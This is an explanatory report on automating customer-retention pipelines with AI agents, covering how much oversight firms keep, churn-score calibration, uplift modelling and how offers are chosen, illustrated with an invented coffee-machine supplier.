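# Autonomous churn-risk pipelines in business: which steps can run without review and how they are tested

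## What a churn-risk pipeline does and how much of it runs unattended

Customer churn is the loss of customers over a period of time, whether they cancel a subscription, let a contract lapse or just stop ordering. To predict it, businesses use a statistical model that takes what they know about a customer, such as order history and complaints, and estimates the probability that the customer will leave within a stated period. This estimate is called a churn score. Traditionally, a retention team then decides whom to call and what to offer. A churn-risk pipeline automates the team's work too. "Pipeline" here means a chain of steps in which each step's output is the next step's input, ending in a change to business records, such as a credit on an account or a new order.

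Firms could build such chains before language models existed, but they can now give some of the steps to an agent, a language model that chooses and calls software tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a database query, a price calculator or a program that sends email. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides the agent's working cycle into five parts. The agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, submits it to a check, and executes it. The result changes the environment, and the cycle starts again. The check matters most when the action is hard to undo. According to Xu, read-only queries can run with little deliberation, while writes and payments call for extra verification or a person's confirmation.

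An orchestrator, which can be an ordinary program or another model, decides which agent or tool runs next and what information it gets. The agents look up information in a system of record, the database a business treats as authoritative on its customers, stock, prices or orders. In many companies the natural candidate is the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds much of the financial and purchasing data, according to TechTarget's *Partial automation is the real promise of AI agents*. For customer data, it may be a separate sales database. If a pipeline takes a price from last quarter's spreadsheet when the ERP system holds a newer one, it will quote the wrong price with no visible sign of an error.

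People use "agent" loosely, which blurs an important distinction for systems that run unattended. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, where predefined code paths control the models and tools, from agents, where the model directs its own process and tool use. If a programmer writes a workflow to look up a price and then check stock, the steps run in that order every time. An agent with the same tools might check stock first, check it twice, or skip the check. That freedom is useful when cases differ in ways nobody foresaw, but it also means that a tester can't list the possible paths in advance. It's easy to combine the two designs by fixing the order of steps and letting a model do the work inside some of them.

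### From call records to letters in Amazon Quick

*Automating customer retention workflows in Amazon Quick*, a public walkthrough from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, describes one such mixture in enough detail to examine, including the prompts and the scoring code. Amazon Quick is a set of tools for analysing company data and automating office work. The pipeline is a demonstration that starts from a fictitious spreadsheet of contact-centre calls, including customers' satisfaction ratings, and a fictitious document of call transcripts.

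| Stage | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find unhappy customers | Pick out customers with a satisfaction rating of 2 or lower, then read the transcripts for mood and causes | Language model |
| Hand over the findings | Download them as a Word file and upload the file to cloud storage | A person |
| Load the call records | Fetch the spreadsheet and read its rows | Ordinary code |
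| Summarise each customer | Work out call counts, averages and rates, then call the scoring tool | Agent with a Python tool |
| Score | Turn the summary into a loyalty score between 0 and 100 | Ordinary code |
| Rank | Keep the at-risk customers and take the top two | Ordinary code |
| Write the letters | Fill in a template that offers a $100 credit | Ordinary code |
| Store the letters | Save each one as a PDF in cloud storage | Ordinary code |

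A model helps build even the steps that run as ordinary code, without a model inside them. The user describes each step in plain English, and Quick's automation tool, Quick Automate, builds it from the description. AWS warns that the result is a "best-effort output" that may need manual review and correction.

The score is a weighted sum. Satisfaction ratings count for 30 percent, the number of calls for 25, how often the company resolved the problem for 20, transfers and hold times for 15, and the share of calls that were complaints for 10. The prompt and the scoring function use different units for one input, and no later step checks for this. Neither the score nor any other part of the pipeline estimates the probability that a customer will leave. The pipeline classes customers as at risk based on a low rating and a model's reading of the transcripts. It then ranks the more loyal of these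 unhappy customers higher, judging loyalty from their calls.

As the pipeline stands, a run can promise at most $200, because the credit is fixed at $100 and the number of recipients at two. The language model influences who gets onto the list, and the agent's arithmetic feeds the ranking. A mistake by the model could therefore send an apology and a credit to the wrong customer, but it could not change the size of the credit. AWS describes the letters as referring to each customer's specific issues, but in the published instruction only the customer's ID differs between letters.

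Despite the word "automating", it is unclear how much of this runs unattended. AWS shows how to schedule the scoring and letter stages weekly, but in the walkthrough a person transfers the list of unhappy customers from the first half of the pipeline to the second. A scheduled run would therefore use an old list unless someone had replaced the file. The pipeline also stops once the letters are in storage, without sending them or crediting any accounts. AWS reports that retention and offer acceptance improved in internal testing with sample data, but it gives no figures, and the published build has no stage that could measure either.

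The demonstration also has no step where a person approves a letter, although the product supports one. According to AWS's documentation, a step can create a task for a person, which leaves that case pending while the automation continues with the next one. The case returns to the queue once the person resolves the task.

Microsoft's *Use Copilot Studio to create a customer lifetime value prediction agent* describes a process that stops even sooner. It lists five steps, from analysing purchase history to recommending a loyalty offer, and assigns them all to an AI agent, but leaves applying the offer to somebody else. Microsoft labels the content "for demonstration purposes". Products for the end of the chain exist, including Microsoft's own Sales Order Agent, but neither retention example goes that far.

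### An invented business: the coffee-machine supplier

Consider a company that does connect everything. It is invented, and so are its figures. It supplies office coffee machines to 10,000 business customers, each worth $1,200 a year in margin, or $12 million a year in total. Each week 600 cases pass through a pipeline of five steps:

1. Selection: decide which customers to contact, from their scores and account history.
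2. Offer: choose what to propose, for instance a free service visit, a credit or a newer machine.
3. Price: set the discount or the new monthly charge.
4. Stock check: confirm that the machine or part is available.
5. Order: create the order or credit in the system of record.

Running the pipeline unattended is attractive because of the volume of cases. Human review here means that a person approves a single case before the pipeline acts on it. Reviewing each case once would require 600 decisions a week, and reviewing it after every step would require 3,000. Mistakes also add up at this volume. The pipeline handles 31,200 cases a year, about three per customer, so a fault in one case in a hundred affects six customers a week and about 300 a year.

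The consequences of a mistake also differ across the five steps. A wrong selection has no effect until something acts on it, while a wrong order can result in a machine being shipped. Amazon's demonstration covers selection and a fixed offer, but has no equivalent of the last three steps, where the supplier commits to a price and a delivery.

### How much autonomy firms grant

Surveys of agents in use suggest that few firms would let all five steps run without human approval, though none of the surveys looks at churn pipelines specifically. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), provides the most detailed evidence. Between April and November 2025, they conducted 20 case studies, interviewing teams that had an agent in production (14 cases) or in a pilot with real users (6 cases). They also surveyed 306 practitioners online, but for the main results they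 kept only the 86 responses that described a system in production or pilot.

Sixty-eight percent of those systems run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed use structured workflows with a preset sequence of tasks. Only one lets an agent explore without such constraints, and only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where errors can't reach live systems. Teams said they deliberately limit autonomy to keep the system reliable. Six restrict their agents to reading data. Systems that deal with outside customers tend to have stricter limits, with fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical points.

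A limit of 10 steps can't be compared directly with the coffee supplier's five, because the survey counts an agent's execution steps rather than stages in a business process. TechTarget says that a process with 10 steps in traditional software could become 50 smaller ones once a vendor breaks it down for agents. At that ratio, the supplier's pipeline might pass its tenth step while still choosing an offer.

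The study's other headline number is that 74 percent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered the question, and they could select several methods. 52 percent also reported using a language model as a judge, and 42 percent reported rule-based checks. The survey therefore shows that about three-quarters use human evaluation, but the evidence that they depend primarily on it comes more from the interviews. Evaluation also includes experts checking outputs during development, so the share of firms in which a person approves every live case could be well below 74 percent.

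Of the 67 systems whose users Pan and colleagues could classify, 92.5 percent serve people, mostly the firm's own employees, and only about five send their output mainly to other software. In an unattended churn pipeline, nearly every step has to send its output directly to the next step, without a person reading it who might notice an absurd discount.

Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup and an online course, and they describe their sample as the leading edge of practice, not a census. If that is right, the typical firm may grant less autonomy than these figures suggest. However, the interviewed teams were running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since superseded, and firms may now allow more autonomy.

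Newer surveys show that more large firms use agents, though not necessarily without review. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares within any single function are much lower, ranging from 12 percent in IT to 3 percent in manufacturing, with marketing and sales in between, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The survey defines agents as systems capable of planning and executing several steps autonomously, so a firm could answer yes even if its staff approve every case.

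The closest 2026 source on oversight is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls one at a time, so it could have missed approvals that happened later in a customer's own software. The sample also covers only one provider. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, while sales and customer service each made up no more than a few percent.

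Even if the low rate of irreversible actions is accurate, it should not reassure the coffee supplier much. Such actions made up about one in 125 calls across the sample, but Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer, which a retention pipeline does every time it makes an offer.

Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. A programmer at a screen can supervise this way, but at the coffee supplier, where 600 cases go through in a week, someone would have to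 be watching at the moment a bad order goes out.

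## Scoring customers and choosing whom to contact

At the coffee-machine supplier, the first step turns account records into a list of customers to contact. This requires a model trained on earlier customers and whether they left. The supplier picks a past date, say 1 January of last year, and builds one row per customer from what its database held on that day: length of the relationship, orders, late payments, service visits and complaints. It adds a column that marks customers who left in the following 12 months with a 1 and those who stayed with a 0. It then fits a classifier, a statistical model that sorts cases into groups, to these rows. Given a current customer's records, the classifier outputs a churn score between 0 and 1.

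The outcome column is hard to fill in for customers who buy items such as parts and coffee as needed, because they stop ordering without the known leaving date that a contract provides. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) recommends dividing the time since the last purchase by the customer's usual gap between purchases. A ratio above 1 suggests a problem. Six months without an order gives a ratio of 0.5 for someone who orders once a year and 6 for someone who orders monthly. The ratio is unreliable for customers with only a few past orders.

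### Which model does the scoring

The usual choice for this kind of data is gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The main new alternative is tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables rather than text, so that they can predict from a firm's own table without further training. In *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, Polas (2026) compared four of these models with carefully tuned trees on five public datasets, three of them from real phone operators. The best of the four, TabPFN-3.5, earned significantly more modelled campaign profit than the trees on two of the real datasets, by 1.9 and 7.6 percent. On the third it led in all ten random splits, but the lead was not significant after correction for multiple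 comparisons. The licence of the version Polas tested excludes production use, so for now a firm with well-tuned trees loses little by keeping them.

The published evidence for using a language model to score customers is weak, and some of it is old. In *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.53 on a churn dataset, while boosted trees trained on 50 customers scored 0.78. Combining the two did no better than the trees alone. Llama-3-8B was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

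*TabXLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained specifically to predict from table rows. In one example, the model's written reasoning predicts that a phone customer will stay because the account is 110 months old and the customer has called support only once. The reasoning is sensible, but it ends in a yes or no, and the phone company needs a probability to weigh against the cost of an offer. The prototype in *CARRE* (Kim, Park and Cho, 2026) instead gets its churn probability from logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, and uses a language model only to label the reason for the risk and explain the proposed action. That seems safer for an unattended pipeline, because a firm can test the scoring on thousands of past customers without involving the language model.

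### Thresholds and calibration

The supplier can turn scores into a contact list in two common ways. It can set a budget and contact, say, the 100 customers with the highest scores each week, or it can set a threshold and contact everyone whose score is above a fixed number. A budget only requires the customers to be in the right order, but the supplier spends the money even in a week when nobody is worth contacting. A threshold requires the scores to be correct as probabilities, which statisticians call calibration. For example, 20 percent of customers with a score of 0.20 should leave.

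Suppose an offer costs the supplier $60 and persuades a third of the customers who would otherwise have left to stay. If each customer is worth $1,200 a year, contacting one with churn probability *p* brings in an average of a third of *p* × $1,200, or $400 × *p*. This exceeds the $60 cost when *p* is above 0.15, which is therefore the threshold for contacting a customer.

Now suppose that 10 percent of customers leave each year, but whoever built the model balanced the training data so that half the rows were leavers. Data scientists often do something like this because leavers are scarce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) reports that leavers typically make up 15 to 30 percent of records, and that adding artificial examples of them helps classifiers find more of the real ones. Balancing the data here makes leavers nine times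 as common relative to stayers, which multiplies the odds in every prediction by about nine. For a customer with a true risk of 5 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19. That gives a score of 0.32, so the pipeline sends an offer that costs $60 and brings in $20 on average. Everyone with a true risk above about 2 percent now clears the threshold. The order of the customers has not changed, so any test that only checks the ranking will miss the problem.

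Polas measured the same effect on 50,000 customers of the operator Orange, 7.3 percent of whom left. When Polas gave TabPFN-3.5 a sample in which half the customers had left, its average predicted chance of leaving was 35.3 percentage points too high. Recalibration removed this inflation. It involves setting aside some customers during training, comparing their scores with whether they left, and fitting a correction.

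Much smaller errors can also be expensive. Another foundation model, TabICL v2, underestimated the churn rate in the Orange dataset by 2.1 percentage points. Polas simulated a campaign that contacted every customer whose expected profit was positive according to those scores, and it earned 15.7 percent less profit than the best cutoff on the same ranking would have. Recalibration reduced the loss to between 6 and 8 percent. No model lost more than 3.1 percent on the other four datasets, so Orange, with its low churn rate, may be unusually sensitive to such errors. Getting the average right is not enough either, since one of the tuned tree models matched Orange's overall churn rate and still lost 8.2 percent.

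A stricter check groups customers by score and averages the gap between predicted and actual churn across the groups. *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles* (2026) reports cutting this gap from 5.1 to 3.8 percentage points by combining two kinds of model. An error of 3.8 points is still enough to put a fair number of customers on the wrong side of a 0.15 threshold.

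### Why the likeliest leavers can be the wrong people to contact

Even a perfectly calibrated churn score only estimates what a customer will do if the firm carries on as before. The supplier also needs to know what difference contacting them would make. Uplift is the change in a customer's probability of staying that is caused by contacting them, and the rule that follows is:

contact if uplift × customer value > expected offer cost

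If a customer is worth $1,200 and the offer costs $60, the break-even uplift is 5 percentage points. The table applies the rule to four invented customers, using marketers' informal name for each type.

| Type of customer | Risk if left alone | Risk if contacted | Value of uplift | Result after $60 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cause | 0.80 | 0.78 | $24 | −$36 |
| Persuadable | 0.30 | 0.20 | $120 | +$60 |
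| Sure thing | 0.05 | 0.05 | $0 | −$60 |
| Sleeping dog | 0.10 | 0.14 | −$48 | −$108 |

A pipeline that ranks by churn score would contact the lost cause first. The earlier threshold of 0.15 has the same flaw, because it assumes that the offer persuades a third of leavers at every level of risk. On that assumption, the first customer's risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.53 and the supplier would gain $260. Polas's profit measure similarly assumes that 30 percent of leavers accept on average, whatever their score, so it can't show whether high-risk customers are the right ones to contact. Software vendors also build the assumption into their designs. Microsoft's retention scenario, for example, prioritises customers with both high value and high churn risk.

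Contacting the customers at highest risk of leaving can waste retention offers. These customers may be so fed up with the firm that no offer will keep them, as Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues point out. Many others on a high-risk list would have stayed anyway. In a churn-prediction tournament that Ascarza and colleagues describe, about 2 percent of customers churned. Customers in the top tenth of scores were about twice as likely to leave as the average, so about 96 percent of them stayed. At the supplier's prices, a $60 offer to a customer with a 4 percent risk would lose money even if it worked every time, because it would save only $48 on average.

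A firm's measure of success can hide whether contacting customers made a difference. According to *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022), a retention team that reports the share of contacted customers who stayed will look best when it contacts "sure things", the customers who would have stayed anyway.

Uplift is harder to estimate than churn because nobody can observe the same customer both contacted and left alone. The standard solution is an experiment in which the firm contacts one random sample of customers, leaves another alone, and looks for the kinds of customer whose churn rates differ most between the two groups. Editing a field in a customer's record and recalculating the churn score shows only how the prediction changes, which may not match the effect of a real change. Kim and colleagues use this method in their prototype, for instance by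 changing a customer's record to show automatic payment. Across 313 high-risk cases, they report a 79.8 percent larger reduction in risk than a simpler method achieved, and they call the reduction "model-predicted". Customers who choose automatic payment may simply be more settled to begin with, in which case moving someone else onto it won't make them stay. The customers were also fictional, since the data came from an IBM teaching dataset.

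### The field experiments

The best-known evidence against contacting the customers most likely to leave comes from *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018), which combines two randomised field experiments with machine learning. The American Marketing Association describes the design in its award announcement, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Each firm made its offer to a random group and made no offer to a control group. The two experiments involved more than 14,000 customers in total. Ascarza then modelled how customers' responses varied with their past behaviour and characteristics.

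Ascarza reports in Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2021) that there was almost no overlap between the customers at high risk of churning and those who responded strongly. At the mobile operator, the time since a customer's last activity predicted whether they would leave but not whether the offer would work, while heavy data use did predict response. At the membership organisation, the gift helped to keep people who had visited within the last year, but people who had not come for a long time became less likely to renew. Ascarza suggests that the gift may have reminded them how little they used their membership.

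According to the AMA, choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of by their risk lowered churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. The magazine article gives improvements of 5 and 8 percent for the two firms on the same marketing budget. Both sets of figures are projections. Ascarza used the experimental data to estimate what would have happened under each method, which is weaker evidence than testing the two side by side on new customers.

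An earlier experiment showed that contacting customers can make them more likely to leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied a South American phone company that encouraged customers to switch to a plan better suited to their usage. The experiment involved 65,000 customers, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. Ten percent of those contacted left, compared with 6 percent of the control group, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*. The same four-point increase would cost the coffee supplier $48 per customer contacted, not counting the offer itself.

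One explanation is that customers who renew out of habit may start comparing suppliers once a message draws their attention to the contract. Ascarza and colleagues cite weaker evidence of this kind of harm from an older study, in which customers who turned down a retention offer went on to churn at an above-average rate. The offer may have prompted them to leave, or customers who were already unhappy may have been more likely to turn it down. The phone company's experiment avoids this problem because the company chose at random whom to contact.

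### Whether uplift models do better in practice

If the highest-risk customers are often the wrong targets, firms should perhaps replace churn scores with uplift models, and some reported results are encouraging. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) retells the case of a mobile provider whose annual churn rose from 9 to 10 percent when it sent an offer to every customer. When it used an uplift model to choose 30 percent of customers to receive the offer, churn fell to 7.8 percent.

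*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a more recent trial at a subscription service that had been messaging every customer whose predicted probability of staying was below 0.391. An uplift model built on randomised data selected just 6.5 percent of customers, and retention was 2.35 percent higher in relative terms than under the old rule. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) gives the same figure and appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers count as one result. *Segment Discovery* also puts retention 3.9 percent above what it would be with no messages at all. If that refers to the whole customer base, and average retention was 50 percent, then the message made each person who received it about 30 percentage points more likely to stay. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a message, so it would be worth repeating the trial before relying on the result.

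The research is less settled than these cases suggest. *Why you should stop predicting customer churn and start using uplift modeling* (Devriendt, Berrevoets and Verbeke, 2021) concedes that earlier work offers no conclusive evidence that uplift models outperform predictive ones, and that case studies comparing the two directly are lacking. *Uplift vs. predictive modeling* (Verhelst, Petit and colleagues, 2023) still found that researchers had rarely quantified the advantage. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of public data from retention experiments. To help, *A churn prediction dataset from the telecom sector* (Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues, 2023) released data from a telecom company. For firms that sell to other businesses, as the coffee supplier does, *Uplift modeling and its implications for B2B customer churn prediction* (de Caigny, Coussement and colleagues) reports good results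 for one type of uplift model on 6,432 customers of a European software provider.

Noise is an important reason an uplift model can perform worse than a churn score, even though it estimates the right quantity. Uplift is the difference between two uncertain rates. Suppose the supplier runs an experiment on all 10,000 customers, divided into 20 segments of 500, and contacts half of each segment. If about 20 percent of a segment leaves, the standard error of its estimated uplift is about 3.6 percentage points. The supplier would struggle to tell a segment at the break-even uplift of 5 points from one where the offer does nothing. A churn score is less noisy because it uses data from every past customer and estimates only one rate.

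*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) shows how the two approaches can work together. Its experiment concerned student financial aid rather than churn, and some of its more than 53,000 students received reminders to renew their applications. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental. Targeting those in the middle of the predicted range worked best, and the study estimates that reminding half the students under its preferred policy would achieve about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone. This supports Ascarza's warning about the highest-risk cases, but it also shows that an ordinary prediction is useful for finding the middle. For a firm of the supplier's size, excluding the extremes and running an experiment on the customers in between may be a more realistic starting point than a full uplift model.

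A customer's value matters as well as their likely response. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by the extra profit expected from contacting them, after costs. It reports that in two field experiments this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did. Uplift estimates also go out of date. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, separate the effect of a marketing contact into the customer's responsiveness, the campaign's design and its timing. An estimate from a spring campaign offering account credits may therefore be a poor guide to who will respond to a free service visit in autumn.

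### Errors that no later step catches

When selection goes wrong, the pipeline usually keeps running. If a customer's churn score is 0.14 but should be 0.40, the offer, price, stock and order steps still accept it because it is between 0 and 1. A wrong output that is valid in form is called a silent error. A human reviewer would be unlikely to spot this one either, because a score of 0.14 looks plausible on its own.

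Some of these errors begin in the training data. One of Polas's datasets had two columns giving the reason a customer left, which Polas removed. These columns are filled in only for customers who have already left, so a model trained on them would look almost perfect in testing. In live use, they would be empty for every current customer, and the model would rate nearly all of them as safe. The supplier's equivalent might be a booking to collect a machine, which staff make only after the customer has cancelled. To prevent this kind of leak, the supplier has to build each training row from what the database held on the chosen date, leaving out anything staff added or corrected later. Duplicate records can also make a model look better than it is, because the training data may contain an exact copy of a test customer's record. Polas found that 10 percent of the rows in the Iranian operator's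 data were duplicates.

Code that reads missing fields as zero can score customers wrongly. If the link to the supplier's service system breaks overnight, every customer appears to have zero complaints, including the unhappy ones. If the missing field is the number of days since the last order, a customer who has been silent for months appears to have ordered today. Zeros can also make customers look less happy than they are. A rule like the one in Amazon's demonstration, which picks out low satisfaction ratings, would count a customer who never gave a rating as very unhappy if the blank became a zero. Polas's data preparation keeps blanks as blanks, which boosted trees can handle. An unattended pipeline also needs ordinary code that stops the run when the share of blanks or zeros in a field suddenly jumps.

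Drift is slower. It happens when the mix of customers changes, or when the relationship between their records and their behaviour changes after training, perhaps because a competitor cuts its prices. Ascarza and colleagues illustrate a changing mix with a firm that starts with 500 customers who each have a 70 percent chance of staying every year and 500 who have a 20 percent chance. Overall retention rises from 45 percent in the first year to 70 percent by the fifth because most of the customers likely to leave have gone, even though no individual has become more loyal. A model trained in the first year that could not tell the two types apart would still predict 55 percent churn in the fifth, about 25 points too high. The supplier can check for drift directly by comparing old scores with what customers went on to do, but a 12-month prediction takes a year to check, and by then the pipeline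 would have handled another year of cases. A shorter prediction period, such as 90 days, would reveal the problem sooner.

The pipeline's offers can also bias the data used to retrain its model. For example, an offer might reduce a customer's risk of leaving from 0.21 to 0.14. The contact is worth $84 and costs $60, so the supplier should make it. But if the supplier makes such offers to all similar customers and retrains the model on the results, the model will score these customers at 0.14. That is below the 0.15 threshold for contact, so the pipeline stops contacting them and their risk returns to 0.21. Uplift estimates can also be biased if the supplier takes them from ordinary campaign records. Suppose past campaigns reduced the risk of contacted customers from 0.30 to 0.20, while the customers left alone had a risk of 0.05. If the supplier simply compared the two groups, contact would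 appear to raise churn by 15 points, when it actually lowered churn among the contacted customers by 10.

To avoid both mistakes, the supplier needs to log every contact and keep a holdout group of randomly chosen customers who receive no action. Their outcomes show what happens when the supplier does nothing, which is what the churn score is supposed to predict. Without this group, the only records unaffected by the campaigns are from before they began, and drift makes those records less useful every month.

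## Choosing the retention offer

Once the coffee supplier has selected a customer to contact, the second step of its pipeline chooses an offer. The safest way to automate this step is for staff to list the permitted offers in advance, with a code, a cost and eligibility conditions for each. The supplier's list might contain a free service visit, a $60 credit, a training session and a newer machine. The list is a closed catalogue if the pipeline can choose only from it and ordinary software rejects everything else. If a language model proposes six months of free coffee, the software rejects the offer because the catalogue has no code for it.

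Without that check, language models do invent items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, without connecting them to the catalogues they were supposed to recommend from. Depending on the model, 0.6 to 2.7 percent of film suggestions fell outside the catalogue, compared with 49.3 to 61.0 percent for Amazon toys. These rates are rough, because they can change tenfold with the method of matching titles. Filtering by the models' stated confidence didn't help, changing the rate by at most 1.65 percentage points. In *SRBench* (2026), models predicting a customer's next purchase from a short history invented items in up to 17.5 percent of predictions. A retention pipeline would normally put its catalogue in the prompt and should do better, but only a check in code rules out invented offers.

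*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) describes a stricter method in which, as the model writes, software blocks any continuation that can't lead to an item in the catalogue. The model can then name only real items, but it can still repeat one, stop too early, or choose one that doesn't suit the customer. For example, a newer machine won't help a customer who is unhappy about late deliveries.

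The simplest way to choose from a catalogue is to use a lookup table. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* proposes one that links the main factors behind a customer's churn score to an offer. For example, a phone customer without technical support gets a free 60-day trial of it. The firm then uses a holdout group to measure which offers change behaviour, and updates the table.

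### How CARRE scores each offer

CARRE, the prototype by Kim and colleagues, compares several offers for each customer. Its catalogue has six actions for phone customers, and it works in three stages:

1. Retrieval: a search program takes the customer's contract, payment method, internet service and monthly charge, and finds the five catalogue entries whose text is most similar.
2. Scoring: for each eligible action, code edits the customer's record as if the customer had accepted, for instance by replacing "month-to-month" with "two year". It then recalculates the churn score.
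3. Writing: a language model labels the likely reason for leaving and, in a separate request, explains the chosen action.

The second stage picks the action with the highest value of this formula:

score = predicted fall in churn probability − λ × (cost of the action ÷ highest cost in the set)

Kim and colleagues set λ, which determines how much cost matters, to 0.25. They assigned the costs themselves, as relative weights rather than amounts of money.

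One customer in the paper's case studies has a churn probability of 0.741, a monthly contract and a $75.40 bill, and pays by electronic check. The table's predicted effect of a two-year contract for this customer comes from the paper, but the other effects are invented. The table also assumes that the customer has neither of the add-on services.

| Action | Relative cost | Predicted fall in risk | Cost penalty at λ = 0.25 | Score |
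|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year contract | 3.5 | 0.330 (reported) | 0.250 | 0.080 |
| Automatic payment | 1.0 | 0.100 (invented) | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| One-year contract | 2.0 | 0.170 (invented) | 0.143 | 0.027 |
| Technical support | 2.0 | 0.120 (invented) | 0.143 | −0.023 |
| Online security | 2.0 | 0.110 (invented) | 0.143 | −0.033 |
| Price discount | 3.0 | none | none | Not eligible: bill is under $80 |

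CARRE therefore chooses the two-year contract. If λ were 0.50, every penalty would double and every score would be negative. CARRE would still offer automatic payment, which would have the highest score (−0.043), because it withholds an offer only when no action lowers the predicted risk. A firm that copies the formula should include "do nothing" as an option with a score of zero.

A λ of 0.25 is hard to judge until it is converted into money. At that value, the most expensive action has to lower a customer's risk by 25 percentage points to be worth taking. At the coffee supplier's $1,200 per customer, that is equivalent to a cost of $300, and the cheapest action would cost about $86. A supplier that knows what its offers cost doesn't need λ. It can apply the uplift rule from the selection step to each offer and pick the most profitable one.

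### One offer for everybody

Kim and colleagues tested CARRE on 313 customers with churn scores of at least 0.5. Its chosen actions lowered the predicted risk by 0.302 on average, compared with 0.137 for choosing at random from the eligible actions and 0.074 for a lookup table. The best simple alternative, which picks an action based on the field that contributed most to the churn score, achieved 0.168. CARRE also chose more expensive actions, so its lead over this alternative was only 10.5 percent per unit of cost.

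A single offer accounts for most of CARRE's lead. When Kim and colleagues skipped the search and made all six actions available, the chosen actions cost 3.5 on average. That is the cost of the two-year contract, the most expensive action in the catalogue, so all 313 customers must have been assigned it. The predicted fall in risk then averaged 0.327, so by the paper's own measure, offering everyone a two-year contract would beat the full system.

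The search stage hurt results because it left out the best action for 14.7 percent of customers, and a longer catalogue would make this worse. When Kim and colleagues expanded the catalogue to 12 entries by adding near-duplicates of the existing ones, the best action never appeared in the top five. Recalculating a churn score takes very little computing power, so a supplier with 20 offers could skip the search and score every eligible offer.

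The results are also very sensitive to λ. When Kim and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 0.50, the system switched almost entirely from expensive actions to cheap ones, mainly automatic payment, and the predicted reduction in risk dropped to 0.122. They chose 0.25 using the same customers on whom they report results. In an unattended pipeline, editing λ could change the offer for nearly every customer at once, so any edit should need the same approval as a new campaign.

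### Why editing a record doesn't show what a customer would do

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CARRE's falls in risk are predictions, not measured effects. Customers who chose a two-year contract or automatic payment may already have been less likely to leave.

The formula also assumes that the customer accepts. CARRE's two-year contract comes with no discount, so a customer with a 74 percent chance of leaving would get nothing in return for committing. Acceptance can be very low even with an incentive. The South American phone company added a $15 credit for each of the next three months to its plan recommendation, but only 828 of the 54,089 customers in the contacted group accepted, according to *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*. At that 1.5 percent acceptance rate, a 33-point fall in risk among those who accept would average half a point across everyone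 who received the offer.

The classifier's predictions for price discounts look even less reliable. The lookup table in the CARRE tests assigns an 8 percent discount to monthly customers with bills of at least $80 and a one-year contract to other monthly customers. If nearly all 313 customers were on monthly contracts, the table's average cost of 2.51 implies that about 51 percent got the discount and 49 percent got the contract. The table's offers lowered the predicted risk in 48.9 percent of cases, so the classifier seems to have predicted a benefit from every contract offer but almost none of the discounts.

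A model that predicts renewals can get the effect of discounts backwards. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers, so they knew the true effect of every factor. Discounts made customers slightly more likely to renew, but the largest ones tended to go to customers who needed the product least. A model trained on these records therefore linked larger discounts to fewer renewals. It also linked more bug reports to more renewals, because heavy users reported more bugs and valued the product more. A pipeline that scored offers by changing these fields would not offer discounts, and would rate a buggier product as better for retention.

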